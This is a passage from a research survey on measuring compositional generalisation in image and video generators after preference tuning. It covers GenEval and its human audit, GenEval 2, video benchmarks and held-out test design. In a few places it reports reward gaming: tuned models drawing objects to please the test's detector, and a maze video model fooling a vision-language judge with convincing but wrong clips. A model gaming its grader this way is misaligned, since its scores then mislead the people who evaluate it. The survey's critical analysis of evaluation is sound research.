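The objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that most object detectors are trained on. The detector gives each object a confidence score, and the grader ignores objects scoring below 0.3, or below 0.9 in counting prompts, where the detector otherwise finds too many. A program checks position by comparing the centres of the boxes around the two objects. It checks colour by cutting out the object, painting the background grey and using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to pick the best-matching colour from a list. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt,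 and the overall score is the average of the six success rates.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on 1,200 images. The judgments matched 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. Objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind and clip art caused many of the grader's errors. Image models were weak then, and the best one they tested got 61% overall.

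T2I-CompBench++ is broader, with separate scores for colour, shape, texture, number, position in two and three dimensions, non-spatial relations and complex prompts. Most of its prompts still involve no more than two objects, as Wan and Chang (2025) point out in *CompAlign*. A language model wrote some of the prompts, and Kamath and colleagues complain that a few are too vague to grade, including one about the flavours of an aged wine. The graders are again other models, such as object detectors and image-text matchers. Their scores are not simple pass rates, so a shape score of 0.57 doesn't mean 57% of the shapes were right.

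### When tuning uses the same templates and grader

Flow-GRPO took its prompt templates and its reward from GenEval, and its tuning data covered most of the pairings in the test. Using the same grader for tuning and testing causes a separate problem, because tuning also rewards images that the grader wrongly marks as correct.

Suppose a base model draws 100 pictures and people would accept 60 of them, but the detector fails to recognize an object in ten of those 60, so the model scores 50%. Tuning could raise the score to 60% by making the objects look more like those in the detector's training photographs, without producing any more pictures that people would accept. Holding out prompts doesn't prevent this, since the same change in appearance can raise the score on those prompts too.

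How much room there is for this depends on how many good pictures the grader rejects. In 2023 the answer seemed to be few.

### The GenEval audit

Kamath and colleagues checked again in December 2025 with eight image models released since 2022. They tested all eight on the original prompts and six of them also on longer, rewritten prompts. Three people judged every picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table gives the percentage of pictures accepted.

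| Model | Grader | People | Grader, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
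| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

For the two oldest models, the grader is within about three points of human judgment, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it is 17.7 points too low. That error is much larger than the two- or three-point gains that papers on new models often present as progress. The grader stays the same while the pictures change, and Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between the grader and human judgment benchmark drift. In COCO's photographs, for example, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, and when Bagel correctly drew one above a bus, the detector labelled it a bird.

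Drift also changes the models' ranking. The grader puts Bagel three points above Gemini on the original prompts, while people put it five points below. And drift hides the fact that GenEval has become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four best models, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

The audit didn't include Flow-GRPO, but it makes Flow-GRPO's score of 95% harder to interpret. The grader scores the tuned model 13 points above Gemini, even though people accept nearly all of Gemini's pictures. Some of that lead must come from drawing objects in a way that the detector can recognize. Comparing one model before and after tuning is safer than comparing different models, but only if tuning doesn't change how the pictures look. Flow-GRPO's tuning did change this, by making the pictures less varied.

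### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues then built a harder test, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts draw on 40 objects (half of them outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), the numbers two to seven, six positions and three actions (chasing, playing with and jumping over). Each prompt contains three to ten of these primitives, with 100 prompts at each length. "Three pink pigs" has three primitives, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five, since "a" doesn't count. The prompts combine the words at random, except that only animals can chase, play or jump. This produces unusual combinations, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

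People graded half of the prompts part by part. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best score for whole prompts, 35.8%. Accuracy fell steeply as prompts got longer. The table gives results without rewriting and the independence baseline for Gemini, which got 84.4% of parts right.

| Primitives in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
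| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Independence baseline for Gemini | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

Gemini does about as well as the baseline predicts on prompts with up to six primitives, and worse on longer ones. One possible reason is that long prompts contain more of the difficult parts, as Gemini got 99% of objects right but only about 70% of numbers and positions. That doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, however. For the ten-primitive prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants", multiplying Gemini's success rates for each kind of part gives 22%, far above the 4% it managed on prompts of that length. The parts themselves probably become harder in a crowded picture, and Kamath and colleagues report that many of the wrong colours and materials belonged to another object. Each percentage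 is based on only about 50 prompts, so exactly where the decline begins is uncertain.

GenEval 2 doesn't control what a model has seen in training. It would still be a useful test for a model tuned on GenEval's templates, because the tuning would not have included half of GenEval 2's objects, any of its materials or actions, or numbers above four. A researcher would have to report results for those groups separately, since an unfamiliar object and a long list of familiar ones are difficult for different reasons.

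### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA to grade GenEval 2 automatically. A model that answers questions about images is given one question about each primitive, and Soft-TIFA records the probability of the right answer. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven questions, such as how many bicycles there are and whether the cows are plastic. For one image in which both counts were wrong, the probabilities for the two counting questions were close to zero and the other five were 0.99.

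Soft-TIFA combines the probabilities in two ways:

- arithmetic mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, which is 0.71 here and estimates the share of parts that are right
- geometric mean: (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is 0.01 here and serves as the score for the whole prompt

The researchers measured how often each grader scores a picture that people accepted above one that people rejected. The geometric mean does so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, a method that uses a single question about the whole prompt.

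The geometric mean ranks pictures well, but it isn't a success rate. If nine parts of a ten-part prompt each have a 0.99 probability of being correct and the tenth has 0.01, the picture is almost certainly wrong. It still scores 0.63, because taking the tenth root reduces the effect of the one low probability. This helps explain why Soft-TIFA gives Gemini 44.6% on prompts without rewriting, while people gave it 31.0%. A later model that scores 45% on Soft-TIFA may therefore not have beaten the human-graded record of 35.8%.

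Changing the grader doesn't end drift either. Kamath and colleagues tried three versions of the question-answering model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version agreed well with people about image models older than itself, but less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, perhaps because a question about one part of a prompt is easier, but the researchers expect that it could drift too. It already has trouble judging actions, for which it gave FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31%, while people gave them 65%.

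### Harder tests since GenEval 2

By October 2026 researchers had moved on to much harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 that the best image models usually fail, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, a model draws boxes or lines on the picture and checks that they fit. A short program then does the counting or geometry. This procedure raised agreement with people from 68% to 92% on a sample of questions that needed it.

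Nano Banana Pro, the best image model in the test, satisfied every constraint on 23.9% of prompts, compared with 5.5% for the original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) and 2.2% for Qwen-Image. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, reached 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models.

GenOlympiad's prompts test reasoning more than the ability to combine familiar concepts. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. On prompts that need a calculation, its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the rewritten prompt could state the answer. The benchmark is also too hard for the models in most tuning experiments. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the starting point for Flow-GRPO, passes 1% of the prompts, so even a large improvement in how it combines objects and colours might not show up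 in its score.

### Tuning on one set of prompts, testing on another benchmark

A benchmark is more informative when neither its prompts nor its grader was used in tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Pref-GRPO*. They used learned rewards to tune FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 varied prompts written by a language model, then tested it on T2I-CompBench, GenEval and their own UniGenBench, which has 600 other prompts from the same source.

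The rewards compared include HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, which are learned models that score one picture at a time. Similar pictures often get nearly equal scores, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread within the group. If four pictures score 0.301 and four score 0.300, they get weights of +1 and −1, just as they would with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Pref-GRPO instead uses a model that compares every pair of pictures in a group of eight, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

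| Reward used in tuning | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 48.2 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 46.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 49.2 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| Pairwise wins (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 51.9 | 70.5 |

Pref-GRPO gained 8.2 points on UniGenBench, 3.7 on T2I-CompBench and 7.6 on GenEval. The benchmarks use different scales and graders, so dividing one gain by another would not give a meaningful transfer ratio. But the five models rank in the same order on all three, which is good evidence that the differences aren't specific to one grader.

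The biggest gain on GenEval was on prompts for two coloured objects, where the success rate rose from 42% to 57%. Improvements in drawing two objects and in colouring a single object explain about half of that gain. Before tuning, the model drew two requested objects 80% of the time and gave a single object the right colour about 79% of the time. If those abilities combined independently, it would have succeeded on about 50% of prompts for two coloured objects, eight points above its actual rate. After tuning, the same calculation gives 58%, close to the actual rate, so tuning seems to have removed most of the extra difficulty of colouring two objects at once. The calculation is rough because these rates come from different sets of prompts, and the 5,000 tuning prompts may have included some of the tested pairings.

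HPSv2 instead lowered the totals on all three benchmarks, while scores for general picture quality rose slightly. On T2I-CompBench, colour, shape and texture improved, but two-dimensional position fell from 28.0 to 22.1 and number from 61.9 to 56.3. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in another experiment, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 63% to 51% on GenEval after tuning on PickScore's preference scores. Rewards like these can make pictures more appealing but less accurate in where they place objects.

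Fang and colleagues wanted one model that was good at composition, written text and image quality. They merged the weights of several specialized versions, then continued training the merged model in two ways. One was GRPO with a mixture of rewards. The other was Flow-OPD, which uses the specialized versions as teachers. At each step as the model in training generates an image, the teacher for that kind of prompt computes the velocity it would have used, and training reduces the difference between the two models' velocities. The table gives scores on T2I-CompBench++.

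| Model | Shape | Position in three dimensions | Number | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.567 | 0.374 | 0.593 | 0.734 |
| Merged model | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.646 | 0.734 |
| Merged model, then GRPO | 0.599 | 0.402 | 0.627 | 0.741 |
| Merged model, then Flow-OPD | 0.629 | 0.457 | 0.684 | 0.745 |

Further GRPO lowered the scores for shape and for position in three dimensions by 0.014 and 0.023. Fang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, a strong term for small losses that left the model well above where it started. GRPO alone probably didn't cause them, since the original Flow-GRPO model, tuned only on GenEval's reward, improved on both scores. The mixture of rewards is the more likely cause, because adding further rewards one by one also lowered the GenEval score from 94% to 73%.

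### Tuning on compositional preferences

Other teams have built preference data about composition. For CompAlign, Wan and Chang wrote 900 prompts that place two to six subjects in rows, such as one object on the left and another on the right. A model answers a question about each subject in a picture, and the score is the share of subjects drawn and placed correctly. Pictures that score above 0.5 count as good examples in tuning, and the rest count as bad ones. Many of these pictures came from stronger image models, so the tuned models could learn by imitating those models as well as from preferences.

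Tuning used 90% of the prompts and testing the other 10%. Stable Diffusion 2 improved from 46.3% to 53.1% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 43.3% to 46.9%. On the most crowded layout, two rows of three, Stable Diffusion 2 went from 29% to 42%. But the test prompts had the same layouts, vocabulary and grader as the tuning prompts, and the split did not keep particular pairings out of the tuning set. There were only 90 test prompts, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 got worse at objects with colours, falling from 35% to 31%.

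Wan and Chang also tested six versions of Stable Diffusion 2 that T2I-CompBench++ had tuned to improve composition. All six scored below the untuned model on CompAlign, five of them by more than two points. With so few prompts, a small loss could be chance, but there is no sign that the tuning helped with these layouts.

BiDPO, described in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), trains on pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. An editing model made about 95,000 altered versions of about 57,000 generated pictures. For example, a picture of a red ball and a blue cube might be paired with one of a blue ball and a red cube. Training makes each picture more likely under its own caption and less likely under the other picture's caption, with extra weight on the part that changed. Both captions in this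 example contain the same objects and colours, so the model can only tell them apart by which colour goes with which object.

The method improved the overall T2I-CompBench score by 10% and the scores for colour, shape and texture by 17% on average. However, the team generated its training pictures from several sources of captions, including the T2I-CompBench test set. It then wrote new captions to describe what the pictures contained, so the training data may not include the exact test prompts, but it probably includes many of the same combinations. The result shows that the training works on combinations like those in its data. Tuning another copy of the model without the test-set captions would show how much of the gain depends on them.

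### The same request in other words

Rewording a benchmark's prompts is a simple way to check what its scores mean, although it doesn't introduce new combinations of concepts. If a model can draw "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella" but fails when the request is phrased differently, its score is a poor guide to how well it will handle prompts people write themselves.

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Qwen-2.5-VL, paraphrase the test prompts. They compared a base model with two tuned models, one trained with Flow-GRPO and the other with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method for image models.

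| Test | Model | Original wording | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | SD3 (base model) | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| Written text | SD3 (base model) | 0.48 | 0.53 | +0.05 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

The base model serves as a control. If the paraphrases had been confusing or had left out half of the request, its score should have fallen too. It rose, so the paraphrases must have kept most of what a model needs. PickScore ratings also rose slightly for the base model and fell for both tuned models.

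The tuned models still did better than the base model on paraphrased prompts. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO's lead over the base model shrank from 34 points to 18, so it kept about 53% of its gain under the new wording. DiffusionNFT kept 47%. On prompts that ask for written text in the image, both kept about 80%, perhaps because paraphrasing the prompt doesn't change the words the image should show.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models had overfitted to the wording of their training prompts. That is plausible, but the control doesn't rule out other explanations. It may not be the model Flow-GRPO started from, which was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because the paper calls it only "SD3".

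The effect of rewording also depends on a model's starting score. A model that succeeds 92% of the time has few failures that rewording could fix and many successes it could spoil. If paraphrasing spoiled 15% of the requests a model would have got right and rescued 32% of those it would have got wrong, whatever the model, a score of 58% would rise to 63%, and a score of 92% would fall to 81%. A score of 88% would fall to 79%, close to DiffusionNFT's 77%. The averages could therefore look nearly the same as they do now even if no model had overfit.

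The GenEval audit makes this explanation less likely. People accepted 92.4% of Qwen-Image's pictures with the original prompts and 94.8% with rewritten ones, and Gemini's rate rose from 93.1% to 96.7%. A strong model can evidently handle rewritten prompts without losing 15% of its successes. But the audit used different rewrites and different models. A better check would paraphrase only the prompts that both the base model and the tuned model get right, and compare how many each model then gets wrong.

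Prompt length could be responsible instead of wording. GenEval's templates produce prompts of a few words, and Flow-GRPO's tuning for that test used prompts no longer than those. Paraphrases written to improve a picture tend to be longer because they add a setting, lighting and texture. Testing with short paraphrases, such as "an umbrella with a cup to its left", would separate the effect of wording from that of length.

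Long prompts can also exceed the limit of the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 rely partly on CLIP, which processes only the first 77 tokens. Kamath and colleagues found that the text cut from the end of their rewritten prompts was mostly about style. Truncation would affect the base model too, so it can't explain the difference by itself unless tuning made the model depend more on the text that gets cut.

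The grader may also explain part of the 11-point fall. Tuning made Flow-GRPO's images easy for GenEval's detector to recognize, and a paraphrase that describes a richer scene may undo some of that. If so, the detector would be rejecting some images that people would still accept. Human ratings of the images from paraphrased prompts would settle this.

### Training on varied wording

PromptRL varies the wording of prompts during tuning to try to prevent the problem. For each training prompt, the image model generates eight images, two from the original wording and six from versions written by a small language model. GRPO compares all eight rewards and updates both models, so the language model learns to write prompts that earn high rewards while the image model learns from many phrasings.

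Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied this to FLUX.1-dev, which scores 0.66 on GenEval without tuning. The tuned model scored 0.94 with the original prompts and 0.97 with rewritten ones, whereas rewriting lowered the other tuned models' scores by 11 points.

The results aren't directly comparable, because PromptRL started from a different base model and its rewritten prompts came from its own language model, which had learned throughout training what suits its image model. A paraphrase from another source might still lower the score. Rewriting prompts also helps the untuned FLUX.1-dev a lot. In the GenEval audit, it raised the model's score from 62.9% to 79.6% by the grader and from 73.1% to 95.3% by human judgment.

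A further experiment varied how many of the eight pictures used the original wording, then tested each model on the original prompts.

| Pictures from the original wording | GenEval score | Position prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The version tuned without GenEval's templates was then tested on them, the reverse of the rewording test. It gained 17 points over the base model, about 61% of the best version's 28-point gain. Most of the shortfall was on position prompts. On prompts for two coloured objects, it scored 0.83, close to the best version's 0.85.

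Including one original prompt in each group of eight worked worse than including none. The language model soon found wordings that produced higher-scoring pictures, so the picture from the original prompt usually scored below the group's average, and GRPO kept making pictures like it less likely. With two pictures from the original prompt, one can score higher than the other, so the image model still gets useful feedback on the original wording.

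To test the effect of varied wording directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same requests, using fixed templates for one and many phrasings for the other. They would then test both on the same paraphrases, written by a language model whose output neither copy had seen in training. Leaving some pairings of object and position out of both copies' training would also show whether varied wording helps with new combinations or only with new sentences.

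## Video models: combinations that unfold over time

A video model has to get everything right that an image model does, and it also has to get the action right. Take the prompt "a red dog runs to a tree, then a blue cat climbs it". A clip can fail it in ways that a picture can't:

- The dog climbs and the cat runs, or both animals run.
- The cat climbs the tree before the dog gets there.
- The dog starts out red and turns blue halfway through.
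- The cat is already in the tree when the clip starts, so it never climbs.

Some of these clips contain no bad frames. Playing a correct clip backwards, for example, leaves the right animals in the right colours in every frame but puts the events in the wrong order. A grader that scores frames separately and averages the results gives both versions the same score.

Under the earlier definition, the animals, colours and actions are primitives, and "then" and "while" are rules for joining them. A controlled test might leave climbing cats out of tuning but include climbing squirrels and running cats. Another might use "climbs, then runs" for tuning and "runs, then climbs" for testing.

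### Two benchmarks for composition in video

For *T2V-CompBench*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) created 200 prompts for each of seven kinds of combination. They took common words from 1.67 million prompts by real users, had GPT-4 combine them into sentences, and checked the results by hand. The table shows how they grade each kind and the rank correlation between those grades and human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the grader and the raters put the clips in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

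| What the prompt specifies | How the grader works | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that stay with their objects | A model that reads images answers questions about six frames | 0.79 |
| An action for each object | Same | 0.74 |
| An interaction between objects | Same | 0.59 |
| An attribute that changes | A model compares each frame with the start and end states | 0.51 |
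| Position | An object detector checks 16 frames | 0.71 |
| Number | Same | 0.54 |
| Direction of movement | A tracker follows points on the object and the background | 0.54 |

When a camera pans right, a parked car drifts left across the screen, so the tracker has to subtract the background's movement to find the car's own movement.

The correlations come from only 15 prompts per category, with clips from six models. The team also used these ratings to pick the best grader for each category, so agreement on new clips may be lower.

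The 23 models tested did worst on attributes that change during a clip. The best score was 0.07 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for actions, because most models kept the attribute fixed throughout. *TC-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for combinations that change over time, also found that existing models handle them poorly.

In three of the categories, a fifth of the prompts describe uncommon things, such as a blue apple bouncing near a pink tree. Sun and colleagues included the uncommon pairings of objects and attributes to test unseen combinations. But something uncommon in the world may still occur in a model's training data, so these prompts can't replace combinations that researchers have held out of training.

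*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 abilities with about 70 prompts each. Four of these abilities bear directly on composition. The ranges below are for four leading models of the time.

| Ability | Scores |
|---|---|
| Unusual compositions, such as mixed species or several creatures acting together | 44–54% |
| An object that changes position | 19–21% |
| An attribute that changes | 8–24% |
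| Actions in the right order | 15–29% |

To grade a video of a river that should turn from blue to brown, a model that reads video answers whether the river starts mostly blue, whether it ends mostly brown, and whether the colour changes. These questions overlap, which helps catch the grader's mistakes. To grade the order of actions, one model describes the clip in words and a language model compares the description with the prompt. Only one object moves or changes in the prompts about position and attributes, so a failure there can't come from confusing two objects. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the captions in training data rarely describe how things change.

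They report that the grader agrees closely with people on every ability, but they measured this by comparing how often each model wins under the grader and under human judgment. With only four models, this comparison gives little evidence about whether the grader is right about any particular clip.

### Rewards that resemble the test

*InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to tune a video model on human preferences. It tuned ModelScopeT2V on about 20 captioned clips for each of 45 animals. The reward came from HPSv2, an image preference model, applied to four frames of each clip. The main evaluation used about six prompts for each of the same 45 animals and again scored the clips with HPSv2. The tuned model produced clearer, more colourful clips, and human raters preferred them.

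The reward gave extra weight to frames near the middle of the clip, because weighting all frames equally caused twitching and flickering colours. Reversing a clip would barely change this kind of reward, so it can't teach a model the order of events. The evaluation tests new prompts about familiar animals, and its grader can't reliably detect the order of events either.

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used far more varied prompts, taking 10,000 from real users. The team generated four clips for each prompt, used an automatic score to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They modelled the score on VBench, the predecessor of VBench-2.0, and also used VBench as the main test. The table shows results for three base models before and after tuning.

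| Measure | VideoCrafter2 | T2V-Turbo | CogVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench total | 80.4 → 81.9 | 81.0 → 81.8 | 79.3 → 79.8 |
| Multiple objects | 40.7 → 52.3 | 51.8 → 52.0 | 52.7 → 54.0 |
| Spatial relations | 35.9 → 48.7 | 41.0 → 37.7 | 55.2 → 54.9 |
| Amount of motion | 42.5 → 32.6 | 27.8 → 29.9 | 31.3 → 38.9 |
| PickScore | 20.65 → 20.65 | 21.15 → 21.18 | 19.81 → 19.79 |

Only VideoCrafter2 became much better at combining objects, with a 12-point gain on the multiple-object score. Its single-object score also rose, from 92.6% to 97.2%, which would account for about four of those points under the independence baseline. After tuning, its clips contained less movement and their PickScore ratings didn't improve.

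VBench's prompts for multiple objects are phrases like "a bird and a cat", with no action, so a still picture could show the same gains in combining objects. The split didn't keep particular pairings out of the 10,000 tuning prompts, so these results cover new prompts but not necessarily new pairings.

T2V-CompBench compares VideoCrafter2 with T2V-Turbo-V2, a version of it whose further training included reward models. T2V-Turbo-V2 scored 0.61 for matching actions to objects, compared with 0.50 for VideoCrafter2, and 0.26 for direction of movement, compared with 0.23. The score for changing attributes stayed close to zero, and the score for number of objects fell slightly, from 0.333 to 0.326. The further training also compressed the model to generate clips in fewer steps, so the reward models may not account for all of the improvement.

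### From scripted prompts to natural ones

Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGPA*, tested a video model on a different style of prompt from the one used in tuning. They wanted to stop walls and objects from bending as the camera moves. A geometry model reconstructs the scene in 3D from ten frames of a clip, then redraws those frames from the reconstruction. A large mismatch between the original and redrawn frames means the clip doesn't show a consistent scene. The team used DPO to tune the video model on about 2,700 pairs of clips ranked by this mismatch.

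Each tuning prompt for the image-to-video model contained a starting picture, an instruction to keep everything in the scene still, and a list of two or three camera moves, such as "slide sideways across the room, then pan toward the main subject". The test prompts were natural descriptions of scenes. On these, an automatic judge preferred the tuned model's clips to the base model's 76% of the time. The epipolar error, which measures how far matching points lie from where the camera's movement should put them, fell from 0.585 to 0.539. In a separate study, 25 people chose the best clip from four models, picking the tuned model's 53.5% of the time and the runner-up's 22.4%.

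Du and colleagues saw no sign that the model had overfitted to the scripts. However, this experiment gives no scores on scripted prompts for comparison. A second one, on the Wan2.2 model, does:

| Measure | Scripted prompts | Natural descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D mismatch (lower is better) | 0.506 → 0.451 | 0.424 → 0.411 |
| Epipolar error (lower is better) | 0.594 → 0.499 | 0.588 → 0.611 |
| Tuned clip judged better overall | 57% | 56% |
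| Tuned clip judged a better match to the prompt | 35% | 45% |

About a quarter of the reduction in 3D mismatch carried over to natural descriptions, and epipolar error got slightly worse. The base model had more room to improve on the scripted prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The automatic judge also rated the tuned model worse than the base model at following both kinds of prompt.

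This tests new wording and new content. The researchers could also have used the scripts to test new combinations with little extra work, since 20 camera moves make 380 ordered pairs. They could have left "pan, then orbit" and a few dozen other pairs out of training, kept each move in other pairs, and then tested the model on the missing ones.

### Held-out requests with human raters

*BlockAlign* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tuned two models that make shopping videos. Each request has three to nine reference pictures, for example of a person, clothes and props, and a script of three to ten shots. In one script, a woman in a khaki trench coat walks beside a stone wall, then crouches by a basket, holding a red fruit. The model has to keep the coat on the woman and show the shots in order.

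The team tuned its own model, RefVid-V4, on data that included 5,000 pairs of clips that people had compared and 10,000 selected videos. For MiniMax-H3, Gemini 4 Argon judged new clips during training. The test used 150 requests not used in tuning. GPT-6 Astra scored the clips from 1 to 5, and five people compared each pair.

| Measure | RefVid-V4 | MiniMax-H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.67 → 3.71 | 3.65 → 3.70 |
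| Following the prompt | 3.79 → 3.81 | 3.62 → 3.65 |
| Keeping people and objects consistent | 3.35 → 3.41 | 3.41 → 3.50 |
| Freedom from deformities | 3.55 → 3.64 | 3.60 → 3.75 |
| People preferred the tuned / untuned model | 54% / 33% | 51% / 35% |

RefVid-V4 provides good evidence that tuning on human preferences can help with new video requests, because people supplied many of the preferences and also judged the results. But the tuning and test sets are separated by whole request, so a coat and an action that appear together in the test may also have appeared together in tuning. The raters judged whether a clip was usable overall. On GPT-6 Astra's scale, the biggest gains were in avoiding deformities such as extra limbs, and prompt following hardly improved.

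*Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring composition with a separate grader. It tuned a model on a reward called VideoAlign and tested it on VBench-2.0. The creativity score, which covers unusual compositions and variety, rose from 41.4 to 45.1. Controllability, which includes changing positions, changing attributes and the order of actions, rose from 30.3 to 32.1. Both gains are well above the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.4 points. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward left both scores almost unchanged. Since each score combines several abilities, the gains may not come from composition.

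### Mazes, where a program can check the path

*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model without learned graders. The model receives a picture of a maze and generates a video of a ball moving through it. A tracker extracts the ball's path, and a program compares it with the shortest correct one. The reward gives partial credit for the steps before the first mistake and for keeping the walls in place. The table shows how often the whole path was right after SFT on maze videos, and after further training with GRPO.

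| Maze type | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 33% | 61% |
| Curved paths | 57% | 48% |
| Traps to avoid | 39% | 90% |
| Three-dimensional | 65% | 94% |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 4% | 31% |

The paper classifies mazes with traps, where performance rose by 51 points, as an out-of-distribution type. A new layout requires familiar moves in a new order, much like a new sequence of events. But a new type of maze can add a rule, such as avoiding traps, and then it doesn't meet the definition of compositional novelty. The benefit also wasn't uniform, since performance fell on curved paths. When the team used a vision-language model as the judge instead, the video model learned to make convincing clips that didn't solve the maze.

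Another approach trains a system around the video model. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to use outside tools to make videos. On 600 held-out prompts, including some about scene composition and sequences of shots, the agent scored 75.6, compared with 56.5 for the video generator alone. Better tools raised the agent's score to 86.1 without more training, so the result is better evidence about effective tool use than about how preference tuning affects a video model.

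### Why controlled splits are rare

None of these studies held out particular pairings of familiar objects and actions, or particular orders of familiar events, from tuning and then tested them. One reason is that generating video is slow. Zheng and colleagues limited VBench-2.0 to about 70 prompts per ability because some models needed more than five minutes per clip on eight A100 GPUs. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, 70 independent prompts leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. At five minutes per clip, a 3,200-sample test like Zhang and Liu's would take 11 days for one video model.

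Tuning takes even more compute. MiniMax-H3's training took 200 hours on 96 H200 GPUs, although the model generates a clip in ten steps. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the original 50-step version would have needed 600 hours. Repeating the experiment with different combinations held out would require another training run.

Weak graders make the results harder to trust. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, note that small errors can build up from frame to frame, and that reliable human labels for timing and motion are scarce. Researchers therefore rely on automatic graders that may be biased and that benchmark drift can affect as video models improve. Averaging over frames also hides brief mistakes. If the red dog turns blue for half a second in a ten-second clip, 95% of the frames are still correct, but a person would notice at once. Zhu and colleagues give this as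 a reason people clearly preferred their tuned models even though the automatic scores rose by only 0.04 and 0.05.

The training reward and the test also overlap more often than they should. InstructVideo used the same model for both, and VideoDPO modeled its reward on its test. Du and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training with one geometry model and testing with another, but the two models ranked the clips identically in all of the more than 3,000 groups the researchers compared. The models were effectively interchangeable for choosing the better clip, so the human study is the more independent check.

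## Language models given several instructions at once

A chatbot might be tuned on prompts that each contain one constraint, such as answering in under 100 words, using no commas, or ending with a question. A user then asks for a product description that meets all three. If the tuned model obeys each constraint 90% of the time, it would obey all three about 73% of the time if its successes were independent. The real rate could be lower because meeting one constraint can make another harder to meet. For example, a model may need more words to list the product's features without commas, and the closing question counts toward the word limit.

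A program can count words and commas and check the last character, so this test doesn't need a learned judge. But the best-known experiments with such constraints instead test whether a model tuned on one list of constraints can follow constraints from another.

### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, the most popular benchmark of this kind, has 25 constraint templates, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Each prompt contains up to three constraints, and a short program checks each one. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%.

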